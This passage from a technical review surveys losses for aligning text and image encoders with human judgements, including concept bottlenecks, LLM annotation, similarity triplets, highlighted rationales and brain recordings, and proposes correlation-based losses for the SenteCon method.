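Parisini and colleagues also discuss image models that score concepts by comparing an image's embedding with a prototype embedding for each concept. SenteCon does nearly the same with centroids. They expect the arrangement of such embeddings to leak information about the task, but they did not measure this leakage.

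Noise in human ratings makes both measures harder to interpret. A perfect anger score would predict emotion labels better than noisy anger ratings do, so it would seem to leak. Averaging over more raters would reduce the noise.

### Proposed fixes

The simplest fix is to turn each score into a yes-or-no answer. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data where the concepts gave no information about the task. A network with continuous scores still reached high accuracy, which can only have come from leakage. With yes-or-no scores, accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should. In SenteCon, though, yes-or-no scores would remove the difference between slight annoyance and fury. They might not stop leakage either, since Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can still encode a lot about the input,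 and 52 categories allow 2^52 possible patterns.

The concepts can also be trained separately. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) says that this independent training keeps concepts closest to their human meaning. However, the task part learns from true concepts but later receives imperfect predictions. The paper recommends sequential training as a compromise that mitigates leakage, but the result on odd and even digits shows that much leakage can remain.

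Mahinpei and colleagues also tried adding an unnamed unit to represent the missing concept, but the unit did not reliably learn it, and the scores for the named concepts still leaked information. Making the concept scores uncorrelated did not stop the leakage either, because two uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

More recently, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, has argued that eliminating leakage is the wrong goal. Real lists of concepts are rarely complete, so a network without leakage will often be inaccurate. What matters is that the extra information stays separate from the concepts, so that correcting a concept still has the right effect. The proposed intervention loss encourages this by adding a second task loss, computed with the true concepts in place of the predicted ones:

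total loss = task loss + λ × concept losses + λ_int × (task loss with true concepts)

The main example is a bird classifier with 500 extra unnamed units and labels for only 22 attributes. With λ_int = 5, it identified 73.3% of birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck without the extra units. The concept scores were about equally accurate, with AUCs of 93.7% and 93.9%.

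Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five attributes or units with the largest weights for each species. On average, the two networks shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two training runs of the independent bottleneck shared (4.5). Without the intervention loss, only 2.0 were shared. The loss therefore seems to have made the classifier use the named concepts where it could and the unnamed units for the rest.

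Parisini and colleagues would not accept this as proof that the concepts are clean, because they found that in some cases networks with more leakage respond better to corrections, and that training with corrected concepts can create a new form of leakage. That objection matters less if the aim is agreement with people. If the named scores match human labels and the classifier gets its other information elsewhere, researchers can still use the scores to describe texts, although the scores will explain only part of each prediction.

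For SenteCon, this suggests giving the classifier some extra numbers, not tied to any category, alongside the 52 category scores. These numbers could hold information about emotion that would otherwise go into the category scores. However, the intervention loss needs the true concept values for the training texts, and Lin and Morency have human ratings for only 100 lines.

### Concept losses for text

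Some text datasets have human concept labels. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a concept bottleneck trained on such labels was nearly as accurate as an ordinary RoBERTa classifier. The concepts were aspects of a review, such as food and service for restaurants or aroma and taste for beers. These aspects largely determine the overall opinion, so they are easier to combine with the task than concepts such as family or money would be.

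The same paper introduces ECO-Concept, which learns its own concepts without labels. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | RoBERTa | Bottleneck with human labels | ECO-Concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 68.2 | 66.9 | 69.7 |
| Beer reviews | 88.2 | 88.3 | 88.5 |
| Hotel reviews | 98.1 | 97.9 | 98.1 |
| Film reviews | 93.7 | – | 93.7 |
| News topics | 94.1 | – | 94.1 |
| Real and fake news | 82.8 | – | 82.8 |
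| Purposes of citations | 85.8 | – | 86.0 |

ECO-Concept learns 20 concepts, each of which gives some amount of attention to every word in a text. The total attention is the concept's score, and a linear layer predicts the task label from the 20 scores. Training starts with the task loss and two extra terms. A consistency loss makes the texts that most activate a concept similar to each other, and a distinctiveness loss is meant to keep different concepts apart. (As printed, both the distinctiveness loss and its weight are negative, which would pull the concepts together, so one of the minus signs is presumably a mistake.)

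Language models then judge how understandable each concept is. GPT-4o looks at the ten texts that activate a concept most and describes what they have in common. GPT-4o-mini uses this description to highlight the relevant words in 100 other examples. If the description fits the concept, the highlighted words should be the ones that got the most attention. The network then trains further with a comprehensibility loss:

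comprehensibility loss = (1/M) × Σ β_m × average of |A_m − S_m|², summed over the M concepts m

A_m lists concept m's attention to each word, S_m lists the highlights on a scale from 0 to 1, and β_m measures the concept's importance to the classifier. If the attention to three words is 0.8, 0.1 and 0.6 and only the first is highlighted, the squared difference is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.36 = 0.41. When GPT-4o finds no meaning in a concept, S_m is zero for every word, so training reduces that concept's activity.

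Sun and colleagues showed people four highlighted texts and asked them to find the one that did not belong to the same concept. Participants succeeded 70% to 90% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 63% to 85% with the strongest rival method's concepts and 25% for guessing. Seeing the concepts also raised people's accuracy at predicting the network's answers, from 81% to 98% for beer reviews and from 71% to 87% for news. In a separate study, participants gave the language models' descriptions and highlights average ratings between 4.1 and 4.6 out of 5.

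These tests do not isolate the effect of the comprehensibility loss, because they compare ECO-Concept with other methods. The researchers also compared versions with and without that loss, but only on automatic measures, at least one of which relied on a language model. With the loss, accuracy stayed about the same or fell slightly, while the understandability measures improved on most datasets. Human judgements would have been more convincing, because a network trained to score well with one language model may also score well with another.

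Learning understandable concepts, as ECO-Concept does, is also easier than matching people's ratings, as SenteCon must. ECO-Concept can learn whichever concepts are easy to describe, whereas SenteCon has to measure predefined ones such as family and money. Even so, between 15% and 40% of the concepts ECO-Concept learned had no clear meaning. No one rated how strongly a text expresses each learned concept, so there is no equivalent of Lin and Morency's correlation.

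*Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) also learns concepts without human labels. It attaches small modules to several layers of an encoder, and the classifier predicts from the modules' outputs. The total loss is the task loss plus penalties that make each concept respond selectively, reduce overlap between concepts and keep their values coherent from word to word. A language model names the concepts only after training.

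The effect on accuracy depended on the task. The method came close to an ordinary ModernBERT on toxic comments and was competitive with other concept-based methods on news topics, but it did worse than RoBERTa at recognising emotions, especially rare ones. Starting from an encoder already trained on the task and keeping it frozen closed much of that gap. To test whether the classifier relied on the concepts, Ranjbar and colleagues compared the effect of removing the concepts that most supported a prediction with the effect of removing random ones. They also checked whether example texts supported each concept's name. Neither test shows whether people would give new texts the same scores, and Ranjbar and colleagues do not treat the names as true labels.

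The largest experiment used labels made by a model. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights and named concepts inside it. They extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents, then trained an automatic annotator to label over a trillion tokens of text with them. Steerling-8B trains on the usual word-prediction loss and three others. A concept loss matches the model's scores for the named concepts to the annotator's labels. A reconstruction loss is meant to keep the information in the model's internal vectors, and an independence loss discourages the unnamed part of a vector from duplicating the named concepts.

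The model adds these parts together before predicting a word, so the score for each possible word y splits exactly:

score of y = (named part · W_y) + (unnamed part · W_y) + (remainder · W_y)

W_y is the output vector for that word. A user can therefore see how much of a prediction came from named concepts. An encoder with both category scores and unnamed numbers could split its task scores in the same way.

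Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the concepts, because the amount of training also differed. Madsen and colleagues give better evidence by training smaller models with and without concepts, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The concepts reduced performance slightly, by an amount that did not grow with scale, and the larger models predicted the concept labels more accurately.

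The project included a study of how easily people can interpret the listed concepts. But a concept that people understand can still have wrong labels. A model that predicts the labels better has learned to agree with the annotator, and whether it also agrees better with readers depends on how good the annotator is.

### Can language models replace human raters?

Rating each of MELD's 9,989 training lines on 52 categories would take about 3.1 million human ratings if six people rated each category, as in Lin and Morency's study. Language models could produce that many labels cheaply, which would make a concept-label loss much more practical if the labels were good enough.

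Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) ran the broadest recent test in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They took one concept from each of 14 political science studies, such as taxes, negative campaigning or emotive rhetoric, and drew 100 texts per study. The three researchers and 13 language models then followed the same written instructions to label whether each text expressed the concept. Krippendorff's α measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

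| Agreement (α) | More reliable studies (7) | Less reliable studies (7) |
|---|---|---|
| Between people | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Between models and people | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The ranges leave out Mistral 7B, the oldest model, which did worse. The other models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

To see where models and people disagree, Nakamura and colleagues compared each model with one person at a time and counted a text as difficult if the other two people disagreed about it. In the more reliable studies, models matched the person on about 89% of texts where the other two agreed and 66% of the difficult texts. In the less reliable studies, the figures were 81% and 65%.

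The models' 66% agreement on difficult texts is higher than the 50% a person would average, so the lower figures do not mean that the models are worse than people on these texts. The average is 50% because when two people give opposite yes-or-no answers, a third person must agree with exactly one of them. The comparison is a little unfair to people, because the texts were chosen because people disagreed about them.

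Such labels are probably more trustworthy for some categories than for others. People agreed closely on taxes (0.75) and fiscal policy (0.73), but their agreement on emotive rhetoric was below zero (−0.02). If SenteCon's categories follow the same pattern, models may produce usable labels for money but less stable ones for positive emotion. Clearer instructions can help. After the researchers rewrote the instructions for one difficult concept, agreement between people rose from 0.27 to 0.64 and most of the recent models also improved, but two weaker models got worse.

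These results may not carry over to SenteCon. The human coders were doctoral students who had written the instructions with help from a language model, while Lin and Morency's raters were ordinary online participants. Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 online participants, who agreed with the doctoral students less than the models did. This favours the models if the aim is to apply a researcher's definition consistently, but agreement with doctoral students is only indirect evidence of what ordinary readers take a sentence to express. For that purpose, the participants' answers are the data to match. The labels were also yes or no, whereas an encoder's category scores are graded.

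Language models could provide graded labels. In the study by Kolling and colleagues, the models' scores for single words reached about 80% of the reliability ceiling. Rating whole sentences is probably harder.

The more serious problem is that language models tend to repeat their errors. If a model treats every mention of a wedding as joyful, an encoder trained on its labels will learn that error. By contrast, when one human rater misreads a line, averaging over other raters reduces the effect, and random errors partly cancel out over thousands of training lines. Using several models helps only if their errors differ.

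Disagreement between models is still a useful sign that people may disagree about a text. Nakamura and colleagues measured it on a scale from 0, when all 13 models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. In the more reliable studies, the average was 0.075 for texts on which the three people agreed and 0.250 for texts on which they disagreed. They recommend that people review the texts on which models disagree. A concept-label loss could also give these texts less weight.

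Such screening cannot catch mistakes that all the models share. Model-made labels therefore seem a reasonable substitute for human ratings during training, at least for concrete categories, but not in the final test. An encoder trained on a language model's labels would naturally agree with that model, so only separate human ratings can show whether it agrees with people more than before.

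## Experiments with losses that train on human similarity judgements, highlighted words or brain recordings

Concept labels take a lot of work to collect because people have to rate every text on every category. Judgements of which things are alike, words that readers highlight to justify a label, and recordings of brain activity are easier to collect or already exist in large numbers. None of these measures how strongly a text expresses a concept such as family or money, so a loss that trains on them would help SenteCon only if the agreement it produces extends to other human judgements.

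### The odd-one-out task

The best evidence on similarity judgements comes from images. In the odd-one-out task, people see three pictures, such as a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, and choose the one that is least like the others. The remaining two are the pair they find most alike. The standard collection, THINGS, has pictures of 1,854 objects and contains the 4.7 million judgements used to make the human map in Studdiford and colleagues' study.

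To train on these choices, researchers turn the similarities S between the three embeddings into probabilities:

p(a and b are the closest pair) = exp(S_ab) / [exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc)]

loss = −ln p(the pair that people left together), averaged over the triplets

Suppose the similarity is 2 for the tapir and the sheep, 1 for the tapir and the cake, and 0 for the sheep and the cake. The model gives the two animals a probability of 0.67 of being the closest pair, so the loss is 0.41. Raising their similarity to 3 lowers the loss to 0.17. Like S3BERT's consistency loss, this loss acts directly on similarities, but its target comes from human judgements instead of the original encoder.

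Guessing gives an accuracy of 33%. Because people often disagree, even an ideal model could reach only about 67%.

### Agreement with and without preservation

*Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017) kept an image network's features fixed and learned only how much to weight each feature when computing similarity. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023) also kept the network frozen, but learned a matrix W and a vector b that change each embedding x to Wx + b.

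Their simplest version, the naive transform, minimises the odd-one-out loss plus a penalty that pulls W towards zero. Their preferred version, gLocal, has a different penalty and an extra term:

total loss = (1 − α) × odd-one-out loss + α × local loss + λ × |W − mI|²

I is the identity matrix, which leaves embeddings unchanged, and m is the average of W's diagonal entries. The penalty therefore pulls W towards a transformation that only rescales the embeddings. The local loss converts each image's cosine similarities with all other images into probabilities, and penalises differences between these probabilities before and after the transformation. The most similar images have the highest probabilities, so the local loss mainly preserves similarities between close neighbours and lets those between distant pairs change.

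The table shows the results for a large CLIP image encoder.

| Measure | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out accuracy on new objects | 46.71% | 60.13% | 60.05% |
| Correlation with three other sets of human judgements | 0.26 to 0.36 | 0.64 to 0.73 | 0.64 to 0.73 |
| Accuracy after five training examples per class | 67.71% | 47.62% | 69.91% |
| AUC for detecting unusual images | 90.16% | 92.79% | 95.19% |

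Agreement carried over well to the three other sets, which researchers had collected in different ways, such as by asking people to arrange pictures on a screen. The naive transform's agreement carried over too, but its accuracy with five examples per class fell by 20 points. Training for agreement had therefore damaged performance on a task, the reverse of the SenteCon study, where training for a task damaged agreement with people. Preserving the original structure prevented the damage with almost no loss of agreement.

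The naive transform lacks both the local loss and the pull towards the identity matrix, so comparing it with gLocal does not isolate the effect of the local loss. A third version, which had the pull but no local loss, preserved the nearest neighbour of 73.7% of images, compared with 76.3% for gLocal and 12.2% for the naive transform. Most of the improvement over the naive transform therefore seems to come from the pull towards the identity matrix.

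Muttenthaler and colleagues also trained gLocal on wrong choices, in which the odd one out was never the object people had picked. Performance on other tasks either stayed the same or got substantially worse, so the gains probably came from the information in people's choices.

The transform did not consistently help networks trained only to classify images. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that it works only if the embeddings already represent the concepts that people use. A linear transform could not restore information that fine-tuning had erased, so a fine-tuned text encoder would have the same limitation.

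### Training whole networks on simulated judgements

A linear transformation can make only limited changes to an embedding, but THINGS has too few images to train a whole network safely. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) reports that powerful vision models immediately overfit when fine-tuned directly on THINGS, and forget many of their earlier skills.

They describe a solution from a paper published in *Nature* in 2025. An earlier version is Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. The method has three steps:

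1. Train a linear transformation on a large frozen image model, using THINGS and a penalty that pulls the transformation towards the identity. The result is a teacher that imitates human choices.
2. Have the teacher judge millions of new triplets from a much larger and more varied collection of images.
3. Fine-tune other models, the students, to match the teacher's judgements.

The students learn from the teacher's probabilities for all three pairs, not just its final choice, so they also learn when a choice is uncertain. Their loss is

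total loss = KL(teacher's probabilities, student's probabilities) + λ × |student's weights − their pretrained values|²

The second term is essentially the L2-SP penalty.

Muttenthaler and colleagues collected odd-one-out choices from 473 people to test the students on new human data. The table shows how often models matched the majority choice. The last column shows how often one person matched the majority of the others.

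| Kind of comparison | Models before | Models after | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Across a category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The student models trained on a model's judgements, but their agreement with people still rose, most for broad categories, where they matched the majority better than a typical person did. Their uncertainty also became more human-like. For broad categories, its correlation with the time people took to choose rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

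The students also got better at classification with only one training example per class, in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. But they did not train on a competing task while learning to match the teacher, so the experiment does not show whether their agreement with people would survive fine-tuning on something like emotion labels.

The odd-one-out loss would be easy to apply to text, since it needs only embeddings and human choices. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that language models have a similar weakness, because predicting words mainly trains them to distinguish between likely alternatives.

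The benefit for SenteCon would probably be smaller than for images. The triplets in THINGS are random, so people's choices mostly reflect broad differences, such as animals against food. SenteCon also has to separate closely related categories, such as family and friends. A line such as "My sister lent me cash" is about both family and money, but an odd-one-out choice would not show which the reader had in mind. Asking people to judge one kind of similarity at a time would solve this, but would be almost as much work as collecting category ratings.

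### Training attention on highlighted words

Highlighted words are more specific than similarity judgements because they show which parts of a text a reader considered important. For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 20,148 social media posts and had three people label each one as hate speech, offensive or normal. For posts that the majority considered hateful or offensive, two or three people also highlighted the words that justified the label. They highlighted about 5.5 words or word pieces per post, while the average post had 23.

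A common way to train on these highlights uses the encoder's attention weights. When a layer updates a token's vector, these weights determine how much information it takes from each of the other tokens. The weights sum to 1, so they can be compared with a target that is high for highlighted words and low for the rest. Mathew and colleagues average the highlights from different people to make this target. *X-MuTeST* (2026) gives a simple version of the loss for text in English, Hindi and Telugu:

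total loss = α × attention loss + (1 − α) × task loss

attention loss = −Σ ln a_i, summed over the highlighted words i

Here a_i is the attention weight of word i. If people highlight one word and its weight rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the attention loss falls from 1.61 to 0.69.

In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) instead penalised the squared difference between the highlights and the weights of a single attention head, one of the many units in BERT that compute attention separately. They compared the resulting model with BERT trained in the usual way and BERT trained with Mathew and colleagues' attention loss.

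| Training | Accuracy | Overlap with highlights | Ranking of words | Effect of removing words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 69.0% | 0.130 | 0.778 | 0.447 |
| Mathew and colleagues' loss | 69.8% | 0.120 | 0.626 | 0.424 |
| Eilertsen and colleagues' loss | 69.6% | 0.539 | 0.753 | 0.417 |

The overlap score (IoU F1) selects the words with the most attention and counts a match if they overlap enough with the highlighted words. The ranking score (AUPRC) measures how well attention ranks highlighted words above the others, without a cut-off. The last column shows how much the model's confidence in its answer falls when the most attended words are removed.

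None of the losses changed accuracy much. Eilertsen and colleagues' loss quadrupled the overlap score, but ordinary BERT ranked the words slightly better, so much of the improvement may come from where the cut-off falls rather than from better identification of the words that matter. The loss did raise the correlation between the highlights and the weights of the attention head it acted on, from −0.08 without the loss to 0.65 when the loss was weighted most heavily.

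The evidence is mixed on whether agreement on words made the model depend on them more. Removing the most attended words lowered its confidence slightly less than in ordinary BERT, but keeping only those words preserved its confidence slightly better.

Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, found a clearer conflict when they compared this method with MRP, which trains an encoder to predict highlighted words before fine-tuning it on the labels. On the English posts, MRP matched people's highlights less well, with an overlap score of 0.141 against 0.539 for Eilertsen and colleagues' method. But when they weakened words in proportion to the attention each received, confidence fell by 0.652 with MRP and by 0.442 with the other method, so MRP had identified words that mattered more to its own predictions.

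The highlights are noisy. Muscato and colleagues report annotator agreement (Krippendorff's α) of 0.49 for the English highlights and 0.62 for a Portuguese dataset annotated by two experts. They also trained models on graded targets, which give a word more importance if more people highlighted it. With one loss that used these targets, the ranking score on the English posts rose from 0.753 to 0.798, while accuracy fell from 69.6% to 68.4%. They trained each configuration only once, so these differences could be due to chance.

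### Why matching words does not ensure matching content

An attention head outputs a weighted sum:

output = Σ a_i × v_i

Here v_i is a vector that the head computes from token i. An attention loss controls the weights a_i but not the vectors v_i, so the encoder can attend to the right words and still represent them wrongly.

Suppose a head attends equally to "sister" and "slammed", and its vectors have three numbers, for family, money and anger. If the vector for "sister" is (1, 0, 0) and the vector for "slammed" is (0, 0, 1), the output is their average, (0.5, 0, 0.5). Its cosine is 0.71 with the family axis and 0 with the money axis. If fine-tuning changes the vector for "slammed" to (0, 1, 1), the output becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and both cosines are 0.58. The sentence now seems to be as much about money as about family, but the attention loss has not changed.

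Other ways of training on highlights can leave the embedding even less constrained. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021), in *UNIREX*, train a separate component, called an extractor, to choose the important words:

total loss = task loss + α_f × faithfulness loss + α_p × plausibility loss

The plausibility loss compares the chosen words with people's highlights. The faithfulness loss encourages the classifier to lose confidence when the chosen words are removed and to keep it when only those words remain. The extractor can share the classifier's encoder or have its own. With separate encoders, the plausibility loss does not directly train the classifier's encoder, so agreement with people's highlights could improve while the embeddings used for the task barely change.

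On five text datasets, the best version of UNIREX beat the strongest earlier methods by an average of 32.9% on a score that combines task performance, faithfulness and plausibility. The combined score does not show how much of the gain was agreement with people. In a separate user study, people found the words UNIREX chose more convincing than those chosen by other methods. This is evidence that agreement carries over to another human judgement, though that judgement is about explanations rather than what a text expresses.

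People can highlight the same words but understand a text differently. In one example from Muscato and colleagues, three readers of a post about immigration all highlighted the same four words, among others, but two labelled the post hate speech and the third labelled it offensive. Highlights would be more informative for SenteCon if readers marked words separately for each category, but they still would not show how strongly the text expresses each category.

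### Training on brain recordings

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records brain activity by measuring changes in blood flow in thousands of small volumes of the brain, called voxels, while a person reads. The person does not have to describe or justify anything. Researchers can train a linear layer to predict these measurements from a language model's internal vectors. Brain alignment is the correlation between the layer's predictions and the recordings on new text.

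Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, used recordings of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading stories from a radio programme. They trained BERT, GPT-2 and a small Llama model with

total loss = 0.1 × word-prediction loss + 10 × brain loss

The brain loss is lower when the predicted and measured activity are more strongly correlated. To remove brain alignment, Merlin and Toneva reversed the gradient that the brain loss sends into the language model. The linear layer still learned to predict the recordings, while the model learned to make them harder to predict. They trained three versions of each model:

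| Version | Recordings | Gradient from the brain loss |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-tuned | Matched to the text | Normal |
| Brain-misaligned | Matched to the text | Reversed |
| Brain-preserving | Shuffled | Reversed |

The brain-preserving version is a control. It goes through the same training as the misaligned version, but with shuffled recordings, which have no real relation to the text that the training could remove.

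Merlin and Toneva then used probes to test the models on more than 200 language datasets, covering abilities such as grammar, word meaning and reasoning. The misaligned models did significantly worse overall than the controls, although both predicted words equally well. The difference was clear for BERT and Llama but not for GPT-2, where it narrowly missed significance with one set of recordings and was inconsistent with the other.

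This is reasonable evidence that removing information related to brain activity also removes information about language. It is less clear that adding brain-related information helps. The brain-tuned models beat the control in every setting, but the control was trained with a reversed gradient, which might have done some damage even with shuffled recordings. The brain-tuned models did better than the original pretrained models in most settings and worse in some. A control trained on shuffled recordings with a normal gradient would separate the benefit of the brain data from any harm from the reversed gradient.

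The study also used probes to measure language ability and did not measure agreement with human ratings, so even a clear improvement would not show that category scores had become more accurate.

The trade-off with task accuracy is clearer in a study of vision models. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) fine-tuned image classifiers with a task loss and a brain loss together, using recordings from people and monkeys looking at pictures. For a small vision transformer, average brain alignment rose from 0.529 to 0.535, where 1 is the highest score that the noise in the recordings allows. Classification accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%.

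Training on one set of recordings usually produced a tiny gain in alignment with others, of up to 0.01 or 0.02, even when the others came from a different species or measuring method. A control with shuffled recordings confirmed that the gain depended on the real data. More recordings gave larger gains, with no clear sign of a limit. But two networks with a different design, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-S, gained little or nothing from most of the recordings. Gokce and colleagues did not test whether the models agreed better with people's judgements.

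They got a larger improvement without changing the image network, by replacing the linear layer that predicts brain activity with a more flexible one that is partly shared between individuals. This raised average alignment from 0.516 to 0.527 on six sets of recordings. The equivalent for SenteCon would be to leave the encoder unchanged and use human ratings to improve how the category scores are calculated from its embeddings.

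## How a loss for human agreement could be written and tested on the original data

Lin and Morency proposed a loss that would train an encoder's category scores on people's ratings of the same categories, but no one has published a test of it. The losses below are therefore proposals. Researchers have tried their main parts on other problems, though, and the public ratings are enough for a first test.

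### Correlation as a training loss

The most direct version penalises a low correlation between a line's 52 category scores h and its 52 average human ratings y:

agreement loss = 1 − r(h, y), averaged over the rated lines

According to *HiVE-VQA* (2026), correlation losses are common in models that predict how people rate video quality. *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* (2025) uses one for machine translation.

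Zhang and Li (2024) ran the closest test on embeddings in *Pcc-tuning*. They trained language models of about 7 billion weights with a loss of 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the cosines of sentence pairs and human similarity ratings. For a model based on Mistral, the average Spearman correlation on seven datasets rose from 85.8 to 87.9 (out of 100). The gain was 5.2 points on SICK-R and averaged 1.5 points on the other six datasets. SICK-R's own training set supplied 82% of the 5,398 rated pairs used in training. A correlation loss can evidently improve agreement on new texts, but it helps most with the kind of rating used in training.

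The gradient describes how the loss changes the scores. Subtracting the average score from h gives h̃, and dividing h̃ by its length gives ĥ. The same steps turn y into ŷ. Then r = ĥ · ŷ, and

gradient of r with respect to h = (ŷ − r ĥ) / |h̃|

For example, the invented encoder B scored "My sister slammed the door and left" higher for money than for family. The table shows one training step, which adds 0.01 times the gradient to each score.

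| Category | Rating | Score | ŷ | ĥ | Gradient | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 1.2 | 0.200 | 0.15 | −0.71 | 2.73 | 0.227 |
| Anger | 1.8 | 0.400 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 2.73 | 0.427 |
| Money | 0.0 | 0.300 | −0.77 | 0.00 | −5.46 | 0.245 |

The correlation rises from 0.33 to 0.70. Money still scores slightly above family, but a second step of the same size reverses their order. In a real encoder the scores would change only roughly this way, because training changes weights that all lines share.

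Dividing by |h̃| makes the gradient very large when a line's scores are close together, as SenteCon's often are. *B2P-Corr* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2026) limits this by adding a small constant to the variance of the scores. It would also be safer to leave out lines that people rated almost equally on every category, because their ŷ is mostly noise.

### A loss that needs no new ratings

An indirect version keeps each score h_c close to the score h⁰_c from the frozen encoder:

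preservation loss = (1/52) × Σ (h_c − h⁰_c)², summed over the categories c

The frozen encoder can score all 9,989 of MELD's training lines once, before training starts. That gives about 520,000 numbers to store.

Nam, Heo and Lee (2024), in *Lipsum-FT*, tested almost the same formula on images. They fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on photographs and penalised squared changes in each image's similarity to random strings of text. The table shows accuracy on new photographs and average accuracy across paintings, clip art, infographics and sketches.

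| Training | Photographs | Other kinds of image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 58.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 88.5% | 54.7% |
| Penalty on weights (L2-SP) | 88.6% | 55.4% |
| Penalty on outputs | 88.6% | 56.3% |
| Penalty on similarities to random text | 89.0% | 59.1% |

The penalty on similarities prevented the drop in accuracy on unfamiliar images without lowering accuracy on photographs. Nam and colleagues also raised accuracy on infographics from 43.3% to 45.8% by replacing the fixed set of texts in an earlier method with random ones. A SenteCon version might therefore work better if it preserved similarities to random words as well as to the 52 centroids.

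*Confine to the Task, Anchor the Rest* (Kowsar, Medri and colleagues, 2026) preserves scores for named concepts, which are read from a sparse autoencoder. The method leaves the concepts that matter most to the new task free to change and preserves the 128 others that are most active in the task's data. It also restrains changes to the weights. After CLIP learned to recognise types of aircraft, its accuracy on a general set of photographs was 72.0% with these 128 concepts preserved, 69.2% with a random choice of concepts, and 66.4% with every concept outside the task preserved. With low-rank adapters alone, it was 53.1%.

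For SenteCon, the equivalent would be to let fine-tuning change the scores for the six emotional categories and preserve those for the other 46. Emotion labels could then improve the scores for anger or sadness without disturbing those for money. But the autoencoder's concepts are not human ratings, so the experiment supports only the idea of preserving some scores while letting others change.

Keeping the new scores similar to the old ones does not guarantee that they will still agree with people's ratings. A correlation is the cosine of the angle between two centred vectors. If the new scores correlate with the old ones at 0.95, the angle between them is 18 degrees. If the old scores correlate with people's ratings at 0.31, as in the ten published lines, that angle is 72 degrees. In the worst case the two angles add up to 90 degrees, and the new scores have no correlation with people's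 ratings. A change in a random direction would leave that correlation at about 0.29, but fine-tuning does not change scores at random.

The squared difference also penalises harmless changes. Adding 0.1 to all 52 scores raises the loss by 0.01 but leaves every within-line correlation with human judgements unchanged. Using 1 − r(h, h⁰) instead would not penalise such shifts.

### Weights and centroids

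The combined version is

total loss = task loss + λ_a × agreement loss + λ_p × preservation loss

The agreement loss should apply to the rated lines and the preservation loss to the unrated ones. They would conflict if applied to the same line, because the frozen encoder's scores are often far from people's ratings.

The three losses have very different scales. With seven emotions, the task loss starts near 1.95 and the agreement loss lies between 0 and 2, but changing every score by 0.1 produces a preservation loss of only 0.01. A λ_p of about 100 is therefore a more sensible starting point than 1. The preservation loss has no gradient at the first step because the two encoders are still identical, so an experimenter should compare the sizes of the gradients after some training. Opitz and Frank gave their two losses equal weight, but both measured squared errors in similarities. The final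 weights should depend on both task accuracy and human ratings set aside for this purpose.

Another decision is whether to recompute the centroids during training. Recomputing them would mean embedding thousands of lexicon words at every step. Fixed centroids need less computation and give the sentences a stable target. *SpectralGCD* (2026) reports a related comparison, in which an image encoder learns to group pictures by their similarity to named concepts. Training the text encoder as well let the two encoders drift together, and accuracy on new categories fell from 78.5% to 75.9% on one dataset and from 87.4% to 86.0% on another.

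Fixed centroids therefore seem the better default, provided the final scores use them too. Lin and Morency recomputed their centroids after fine-tuning, so a test should report results with both fixed and recomputed centroids.

### Ways the losses could fail

An encoder could lower the agreement loss by learning which categories people rate high overall, without getting better at distinguishing one line from another. Personality psychologists have the same difficulty when they correlate two people's ratings across traits, because most people resemble the average person. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* compares self-ratings with another person's ratings for 4,115 pairs. The average correlation was 0.57, but only 0.41 after standardizing each trait, which removes the average profile. In genetics, *Systema* finds that predicting the average response for every experiment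 works about as well as several leading models.

The remedy is to correlate in both directions:

two-way agreement loss = (1 − average r within lines) + (1 − average r within categories)

The second part measures, for example, whether the lines that people rate high on family also get the highest family scores. A model that gives every line the same scores gets no benefit from this part. Huang, You and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Distillation from A Stronger Teacher*, used a loss of this form to train small image classifiers on the outputs of larger ones. It raised one classifier's accuracy from 69.8% to 72.1%, while training to match the outputs exactly raised it to 70.7%. They gave each of the two parts twice the weight of the task loss.

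Correlations within categories need many lines. *Accuracy in Judging Others' Personalities* warns that scores for single traits are unstable when people judge only a few others, and a category such as death may apply to only one or two of the 100 rated lines. Training in small batches makes this worse. Yan and colleagues prove that small batches introduce a gradient bias that shrinks only in proportion to the batch size, and they correct for it with running averages. Because the rated lines are few and short, processing them all in one batch would be simpler.

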